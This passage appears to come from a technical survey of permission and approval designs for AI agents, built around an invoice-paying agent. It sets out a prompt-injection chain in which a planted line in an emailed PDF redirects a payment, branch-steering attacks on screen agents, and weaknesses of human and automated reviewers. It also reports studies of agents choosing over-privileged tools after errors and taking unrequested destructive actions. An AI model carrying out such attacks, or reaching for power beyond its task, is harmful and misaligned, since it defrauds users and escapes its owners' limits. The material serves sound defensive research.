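All of this depends on the harness being able to identify the action. Rule 5 needs an amount, but a request to click at (640, 412) doesn't contain one. Asking a person doesn't solve the problem if the prompt gives only the coordinates.

One remedy is for the harness to look up what is at the point to be clicked. Web browsers keep a structured description of each page, and operating systems provide screen readers with a similar description of many applications. The harness can use these descriptions to identify a button labelled "Confirm payment" and apply an ask rule to buttons with such labels. However, whoever builds the page chooses the label. A harmful button can be labelled "Continue", and a legitimate payment button can be labelled "OK" without the amount. Some applications draw their buttons as plain images with no description. The page can also change between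 the lookup and the click.

Rules for each site or application are broader but don't rely on labels. In Claude's browser extension, the automated reviewer by default lets the agent go to sites the user has named, and blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to a different site. For the invoice agent, the company could allow clicks on the supplier portal and refuse all clicks on the bank's site. But such a rule can't distinguish downloading an invoice from changing bank details on the same portal.

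The most precise remedy is to replace clicks with a named tool. If the agent requests `pay(supplier, amount, invoice)`, the system can check every condition in the policy against a value, and a person asked to approve the request can understand it. Someone has to build the tool, and the bank has to let programs make payments. The company must also stop the agent from paying through the bank's website.

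It makes sense to use the remedies together. Payments and other actions that are hard to reverse should have named tools, and the agent should be blocked from doing them through the screen. It can use the screen for everything else, but only on a list of permitted sites. If a risky site has no such tool, the harness can check the messages the browser sends, which is the level at which Christodorescu and colleagues recommend checking, or leave that step to a person.

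### Permissions computed for each task

The eight rules are the same every day. An administrator can read them in advance, and a stranger's email can't alter them. But they also permit actions that a task doesn't need. When the bookkeeper only wants to know how many invoices have arrived, the agent can still make payments.

A system could instead compute the permissions from the request. Noyan (2026) tested this in September, in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, with 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, chosen from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the list from the task description, and tested it on the other 100. The system granted a permission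 only if both the department's fixed limit and the model allowed it.

To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk and compared each design with an agent that holds all 15 permissions. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of the total weight, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

However, the combined system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for use in a real company should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks and keep its precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, at 0.90 or above. No version met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks in the main comparison, but its precision was 0.84. The 84.4% figure is also somewhat inflated, because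 it counts permissions that the system removed by mistake, and because few companies would give an agent all 15 permissions to begin with.

Every task in the test was legitimate, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the model will grant too much if someone tampers with the task description. Using a fixed allowlist to decide one permission, external email, improved precision and reduced the number of tasks given too few permissions. A third of the remaining excess risk came from "read a database", which doesn't distinguish harmless data from sensitive data. Better-defined permissions may therefore help more than a better model.

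*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) revises the permissions during the task. It starts with general rules, and a language model adds rules to suit the user's request. After a tool returns a result, the model checks whether the rules need to change and, if so, rewrites them. The rules are ordinary code that allows or forbids a tool call under stated conditions. A rule that blocks a call can also specify what to do instead.

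Revising the rules lets the agent respond to what it finds, but it also gives an attacker a way to weaken them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that planted text in a tool result may lead the model to loosen the rules. An email announcing a supplier's new bank details could do this to the invoice agent. Progent seems to have changed since. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a May 2026 revision that they describe as narrowing permissions automatically but widening them only with approval. Requiring approval closes the gap but produces more prompts.

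Whatever method a company uses, the computed permissions should only narrow the fixed ones, as in the overlap rule, so that a misread task can't give the agent permissions beyond the fixed ones.

### A price on permissions

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each borrowed permission uses part of a budget that slowly refills. The agent can see how much each permission uses and return it early to conserve the budget. When the budget runs out, the system revokes all borrowed permissions.

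The price per minute is

cost = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*),

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight *w* reflects power, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a combination that the organisation forbids, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside all together. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination already present. One of the three gives *s* = 1.5 and two give *s* = 3. The system refuses any request that would complete the set, whatever the budget.

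In their example, a programming agent has to repair a public project. It has read comments from strangers, so *s* is 1.5, and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write as well would add an outside channel, raising *s* to 3 and the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, borrows write access only when it has a fix and returns it after six minutes uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions from the start, for all 20 minutes, would use 240.

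These numbers come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, and nobody has yet tested the whole design. The budget does guarantee a cap on the extra authority an agent can hold over time, even if the agent ignores the prices, provided that every route to the company's systems passes through the budget-keeper. According to the paper, this limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds.

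### Agents that choose more power than they need

The case for prices rests partly on evidence that agents use powerful tools without needing them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which found that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases. The study used 544 simulated scenarios with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks.

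In these scenarios, each weaker tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent tried it. Yang and colleagues counted a failure if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every weaker one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but chose one after a single error in 13 and after two errors in 35.

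The headline figure therefore mostly reflects how agents react to errors. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios and also tried some without errors. Two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of the scenarios without errors, and used one prematurely in 56.6% and 63.4% of those with errors. Absolute rates also vary with the set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% and the rerun measured 12.9%. Behaviour under errors still matters in real offices, because supplier portals and banking sites do go down.

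The rerun mainly tested whether telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps. This partly tests the idea behind visible prices, though with no budget to enforce them. For Qwen3.5-397B, labels on the tools cut premature use of powerful tools from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of this gain was only a delay, because the agent tried each weaker tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool anyway, when a second try with a weaker one would have worked. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer the least power did better, raising the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, but the agent still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

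An allow rule that grants more than the agent needs is therefore risky, even if the agent isn't expected to use the excess. If the invoice agent has one tool for paying a single invoice and another for paying a whole batch, it may try the batch tool when the single-invoice tool returns an error. The company can prevent this by removing the batch tool.

### How rules loosen in use

Rules also mostly become more permissive over time. A prompt that interrupts work gives the user a reason to add an allow rule, but a rule that is too broad usually causes no trouble that would lead the user to narrow it. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, telling Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command permanently approved that command in that project, while the same choice for file edits lasted until the end of the session.

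Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. Allowing a whole language is hardly narrower than allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or start any other command. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everybody who wrote a rule had in effect allowed everything; otherwise, about half had.

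Many users bypassed the rules. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in the prompt-skipping mode. Some of those sessions may have run inside a container or virtual machine, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the figure doesn't count these separately. Anthropic published the numbers to argue for replacing prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that hand-written rules fail. But the figures also reflect badly on its earlier default, which makes them more credible.

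One response is to ignore the broadest rules. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the harness sets aside any allow rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code but keeps narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)`. Another is to review rules by how often they are used. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest a regular audit that proposes adding permissions the agent keeps borrowing and removing those it never uses. The owner decides on each proposal. For the invoice agent, an administrator could review the allow rules every quarter and delete those that no task had needed.

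### What products ship with

Most users never write a policy, so the default settings matter a lot. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer judges most of the actions that used to prompt the user for approval. Customers on Enterprise plans or with an API key still start in manual mode, according to the documentation, though Anthropic plans to move them too.

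| Product | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on a Pro, Max or Team plan | Most reading, and edits in the working folder | An automated reviewer allows or blocks them |
| Claude Code, with an Enterprise plan or API key | Reading | The harness asks the user |
| Codex, on the user's machine | Commands within the sandbox, without network access | The sandbox blocks them, and an approval policy governs when Codex asks |
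| OpenAI's sample code for computer use | Actions that pass the developer's checking function | The program stops, or asks if the developer has added an approval step |

According to the University of Texas at Austin slides, Codex has separate settings for what a command can touch (`sandbox_mode`) and when a person has to decide (`approval_policy`). Claude Code's rules partly combine the two. Because Codex separates them, a user can reduce the number of prompts without giving the agent more access.

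Claude Code also falls back to the stricter setting in case of doubt. If automatic mode is unavailable, the session starts in manual mode. A project's settings file can't start a session in automatic mode or in the mode that skips prompts. This precaution is sensible because people often download projects from strangers, who could otherwise use the file to loosen the agent's rules.

Any of these defaults would need changes to suit the invoice agent. In an accounts department, the right starting point is `dontAsk` or a similar mode, with a short list of allowed actions and explicit deny rules for the payroll folder.

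### Harmless apart, harmful together

One objection to the whole approach is that rules apply to one action at a time, while some harms take several actions. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent correct supplier records in the ledger, because addresses change, and also lets it pay any account that matches the ledger. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent pay anyone, because it can enter a new account number and then pay it. Limits on amounts have the same weakness. Rule 5 requires a person to approve a payment of £1,960, but four payments of £490 would go through without approval if the ledger showed four invoices.

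A natural response is to ban certain combinations of permissions. Noyan tested three such bans, including one on combining database access with the ability to make web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work required both. The bans had no effect while the task-based model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the model and left only the department limits, the bans cut weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% in three of the six departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there.

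Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 failed because the system applied the bans too early. These tasks did not need both permissions in a forbidden pair, but their department held both, so the system removed one before work began. Noyan concludes that the harness should wait until the agent has used one permission and then refuse the other, though the study did not test this. The invoice agent could then correct a supplier's record or pay that supplier, but not do both in the same task.

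Permission rules must also account for what an agent retains after it loses access to a source. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa treat a session as holding private data from the moment the agent reads any until the system discards the agent's entire context, even if the agent gave up its access long before. In their simulated attack, the system refuses to let the agent publish after it has read private code and lost access to it. The method also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public project, which then requires an exception from the owner. It can't track data that the agent has passed to an unrelated person or system.

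Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many actions is one of the main unsolved problems in the field. Spending is one of the easier cases, because the company can set a daily limit on the agent's bank account that covers every payment, no matter which session or tool made it.

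## Permissions that narrow once the agent has read untrusted content

The invoice agent's eight rules treat a given payment the same way throughout a session, but a payment that was safe can become doubtful after the agent reads something new. Suppose the agent has read only the bookkeeper's request and the company's ledger, and it asks to pay a supplier called Harlow Paper £340. One of those two sources or a mistake by the model must have prompted the payment request. Once the agent has opened a PDF from a stranger, the PDF could have prompted it instead, but the harness receives the same payment request in either case.

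Surapani and colleagues argue that each authorisation decision should consider both whose authority the agent is using and where the content that prompted the action came from. The eight rules mostly deal with authority.

Suppose the company has replaced rule 4, which forbade changes to suppliers' details, with a rule that lets the agent update bank details in the ledger, so that the bookkeeper can dictate changes. An attacker then emails an altered copy of a genuine £340 invoice, with a planted instruction to change Harlow Paper's account number.

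1. The agent opens the PDF, and its text enters the model's context, which is all the text the model is working from.
2. The model treats the planted line as part of its task and requests the change. The new rule allows it.
3. The model requests the payment. The attacker's account number now matches the ledger, so the harness pays.

The bookkeeper might have asked for either action herself. A better design has to break this chain without blocking her own updates.

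### Two rules about combinations

The simplest approach is to deny the agent certain combinations of powers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant text that tells an agent with all three to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison is especially worried about people who connect tools from several vendors, because no vendor can make the combination safe.

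The lethal trifecta is about stolen data, whereas the planted invoice steals money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

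An agent that needs all three in one session must have supervision, such as human approval. Restricting an agent to any permitted pair makes it less useful, as Meta illustrates with hypothetical agents.

| Pair | What the agent gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Acting without confirmation | A travel assistant that knows the user's private details but asks before it books or pays |
| A and C | Private data and logins | A research assistant that browses the open web from a sandbox |
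| B and C | Text from unknown authors | A programming agent that changes internal systems but reads only material from approved authors |

The invoice agent reads strangers' mail, has access to the bank account and makes payments, so it can't run unattended in one session. The company could split the work between two sessions. One would read the mail and file the invoices, without access to the ledger or the bank. The other would start with an empty context and pay what the ledger shows as due. The paying session couldn't look at an invoice to resolve a discrepancy, and the filing session mustn't leave it any notes, since a note could contain the planted line.

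Meta also lets an agent change which pair of capabilities it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It has to lose that ability first because any text planted in a web page stays in its context after it stops browsing.

The rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly approve a warning. The rule also depends on what the company considers sensitive. If nobody considers the supplier list sensitive, an agent that reads strangers' mail could edit the list without breaking the rule.

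### A label that follows the data

The harness can make this kind of decision for each action instead of each session. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe systems that label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two labels. The agent's context has a label too, which changes to untrusted as soon as the model reads something untrusted. Two policies cover most cases:

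- Trusted action: the harness carries out a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- Permitted flow: the harness sends data only to recipients who may read it.

Under the first policy, the bookkeeper can still dictate a new account number, because the context contains only her words and the company's records. After the agent opens the PDF, the harness refuses the same update or asks her about it, which stops the attack at step 2.

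The policy also holds up legitimate payments, because once the agent has read a single email from a stranger, every later payment in that session needs approval. The harness could clear the context and start again, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent would then lose everything it had learned.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. In 2023, Willison proposed pairing a privileged model that sees the user's request and can use tools with a quarantined model that reads untrusted content but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds on this idea. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works.

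Suppose the bookkeeper types, "Pay the Harlow Paper invoice that came in today." Before anything opens the email, the privileged model writes a short program:

```
invoice = open_latest_invoice("Harlow Paper")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = ledger_account("Harlow Paper")
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The planted text may corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that answer only fills in `amount`. No line of the program changes bank details, so step 2 of the attack can't happen.

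The DeepMind researchers pointed out that using two models is not enough by itself. If the program had used the quarantined model to extract the account number, the planted text could have substituted the attacker's number without adding a step to the program. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and any value derived from it inherits those tags. The interpreter checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. In this example, `account` is trusted because it comes from the ledger, and `amount` is untrusted because it comes from the PDF. The company could require a trusted account for every payment and have the bookkeeper confirm any untrusted amount.

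CaMeL makes these checks while the program runs, so a task may fail halfway. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before it starts. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules such as

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. Under the rule, the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. The program above fails because its amount comes from the PDF. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can try again, perhaps by taking the amount from the ledger. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

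Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that doesn't just add more AI, though he noted that it builds on his own proposal. He also worried about approval fatigue and the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A fixed plan doesn't work when the steps themselves are in the untrusted content. If the bookkeeper types, "Do what the auditor's email asks," the privileged model can't write the program without reading the email. Christodorescu and colleagues note that users often want an agent to change course because of something it reads. An agent asked to summarise a problem report may find that the report depends on a second one and decide to cover both. A plan that ignores all new instructions prevents useful changes like this as well as harmful ones. Whether a change is welcome depends on where the new instruction came from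 and how much it changes the task.

Fides, an earlier system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read an untrusted document, but doing so marks the model's context as untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues extended Fides into an agent called Prudentia, which can also ask the user to endorse the document. If the user agrees, the harness relabels the document as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, the user would answer one question instead of approving ten actions. But endorsement gives the whole document the user's authority. If the bookkeeper endorsed the altered invoice without noticing the planted line, the agent could change the bank details without asking again.

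### What CaMeL stops, and what it costs

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) adapted it for teams in which one agent hands parts of the task to others. They ran 949 tasks under attack for each model and set-up. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

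| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the table can't show how much CaMeL would help it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker who adapts to the defence might still succeed against that model.

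In all the attacks that got past agents that each ran CaMeL, one agent copied untrusted text into its message to another, and the second agent's planner treated the message as its user's instructions. This could happen in the accounts department if a mail-reading agent told a payment agent in free text whom to pay. The extended version bans tool output from the message and passes it separately, as data that the second planner can't see.

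Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports testing CaMeL on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for an agent using SecureClaw. This comparison deserves some caution because it comes from a rival and used an adapted version of CaMeL. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better planners seem to lose less. CaMeL also requires better tool documentation, because the planner has to know what form a tool's results will take before it sees any.

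Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair to defences like CaMeL. In practice, an undefended agent would ask a person before each consequential action, but in benchmarks it acts freely and the task counts as completed. They instead counted the approvals each design would need on the tasks it completed. On AgentDojo, labels and policies alone cut the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion, and Prudentia cut it by up to 1.9. This seems the right comparison for the invoice agent, since the company would otherwise have the bookkeeper approve the agent's payments. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person approves every necessary action, so their counts don't measure how well a person would catch a bad one.

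### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

CaMeL's program works with named tools. An agent that works through the screen usually looks at it before each click, which is exactly what the planner must not do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, get around this by having the planner write out every situation it can foresee. Each part of the plan has three stages:

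1. Observe: a quarantined model describes the current screen.
2. Verify: another quarantined model compares the description with something the planner predicted, such as "the login page is open", and answers yes or no.
3. Act: the interpreter follows the branch for that answer, which may click at coordinates the first model found.

These plans are long. They average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

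Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is based on the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the defence. With the defence, it solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is the relevant one for an office agent, because a failed attempt at a payment may already have sent the money. The undefended agent was limited to 15 steps, so 109 understates how many tasks the model could solve. Newer models may narrow the gap, since results depended mostly on the planner's quality.

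The main remaining weakness is what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Planted content can affect which branch the interpreter takes and where it clicks, though it can't add an action to the plan. For example, an advertiser could make part of an advert look like a button the plan relies on. CaMeL's policies don't help much, because a click has no meaning they can check.

In tests, some attacks still worked against two further defences, one comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and the other asking a second model to confirm the target. Making the checks stricter blocked more legitimate actions. Steering an agent through a specific task such as a bank transfer is harder, because the attacker would have to fool several checks in a row.

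### Google's design for Chrome

Google took a different approach for the agent in its Chrome browser. The planning model reads web pages and is therefore vulnerable to planted text (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*), so Chrome puts several checks around it.

One is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered web page, so text on the page can't instruct it directly. If it vetoes an action, the planner gets feedback and can try again, or return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic's isolation also limits its judgement. If the bookkeeper had asked the agent to update the ledger, a change of account number might look like part of the job.

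Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent can use for each task. The agent can only read one set of sites, but can read, click and type on another. A component that doesn't see web content decides which sites are relevant. If a page includes an advert from a site outside both sets, the model never receives the advert. A compromised agent can therefore send data only to sites where it can click and type. If the model composes a web address, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public address, because an address can itself contain stolen data.

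The first release was simpler than this design and tracked only the sites where the agent could write. Parker said Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before refining them.

Finally, Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or ask the user to finish the step. This wording is weaker because some of these checks depend on models. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic or the confirmations fail.

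### Where each design stops the planted invoice

The table covers the case where each design uses the company's loosened rules and the bookkeeper has asked only for the payment. For Chrome, it covers only the case where the ledger and the bank are also websites.

| Design | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the lethal trifecta | The attack may succeed, since no private data has to leave the company |
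| Rule of Two, one session | The harness asks the bookkeeper at step 2 |
| Rule of Two, split sessions | The filing session can't change the ledger at step 2, and the paying session never sees the planted line |
| Trusted and untrusted labels | The harness refuses the change at step 2 or asks the bookkeeper, and treats the payment the same way |
| CaMeL with named tools | The plan contains no step 2, and the payment goes to the account already in the ledger |
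| CaMeL on a screen | The plan contains no step 2, but a deceptive page could still misdirect a click |
| Chrome | The critic should veto step 2; if it doesn't, the agent should still ask before paying, though the ledger may already be wrong |

The company can get much of this protection without installing CaMeL. Its harness can block changes to bank details in any session that has opened mail, and it only needs to record whether each session has done so. The bookkeeper can still dictate a new account number in a fresh session. The payment tool should take the account and the amount from the ledger, and the agent must not copy either into the ledger from an emailed invoice.

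## What human approval catches in practice

Several defences against planted instructions fall back on asking the bookkeeper, as does rule 5 of the invoice agent's policy, which covers payments over £500. Asking her protects the company only if she refuses the harmful requests. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer, whether a person or a program, refuses. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large study that found people's catch rate was low.

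### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered an agent's approval prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer.

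The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic reports that 800 commands were stopped only by the reviewer and 6 only by people. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
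|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, but they caught 6. Commands that get past the reviewer seem to be hard for people to catch too, so an ordinary approval prompt adds little protection. The calculation also assumes that people would stay equally careful if they knew a reviewer was checking, but they might well be less careful.

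### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had an interest in this result, as it did in its figures on allow rules, because a low score for people supported its change of default. The testers may have scored lower because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command wiped the disk. But they should also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look routine. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

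The study also covers only one kind of danger, harmful commands. A bookkeeper who sees a request to pay Harlow Paper £1,450 may remember paying that invoice last week, so she could do much better than 13.6% on payments.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this experiment. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may be the ones who click through them quickly.

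The figures describe typical testers, and a careful user may do better. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account of the automated reviewer that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

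### Approval rates are not catch rates

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier report put the figure at 93%. It would be wrong to conclude that users catch only 3% of harmful actions, because the approval rate counts every prompt and most prompts are harmless. If *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, then

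refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose 10 in 1,000 prompts are harmful. A user who refuses those 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97% of prompts and catches every harmful one. A user who refuses 30 harmless prompts and approves the rest also approves 97%, but catches none of the harmful ones.

Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may be true, but if harmful prompts are rare, careful users would also approve almost everything.

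Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands. But this isn't a catch rate either, because users can reject a safe plan if it doesn't do what they asked or if another approach would be better. To calculate a catch rate, Anthropic would have to know which plans were harmful and how many of those users rejected.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

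Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Approving actions without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample is not representative, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

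### Fatigue, before agents and since

NIST warns that relying heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack on two-step login, in which a criminal sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks constantly trains its user to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Approving by habit also undermines accountability, which is one reason for asking. If a bookkeeper approves a fraudulent transfer without reading the request, the company's records will show that she authorised it.

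Researchers were studying the problem well before AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the screens that listed an app's permissions before a user installed it. It found that few users paid attention to the screens or understood them, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

Browser warnings had better results. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that many users heeded them, and that their effectiveness depended strongly on design. One likely reason is that browsers show a warning only when they detect a possible problem, whereas Android at the time showed its permission screen before every installation. Most of an agent's approval prompts resemble the Android screen, because the harness shows them for certain kinds of action and usually nothing is wrong.

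*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These counts come only from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents harm.

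*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that, besides fatigue, how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent and how much time they have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities a person needs to do it. Anthropic's falling catch rate is consistent with this, but it covers only a single session.

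### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, many stop approving its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. Anthropic explains that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that users can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

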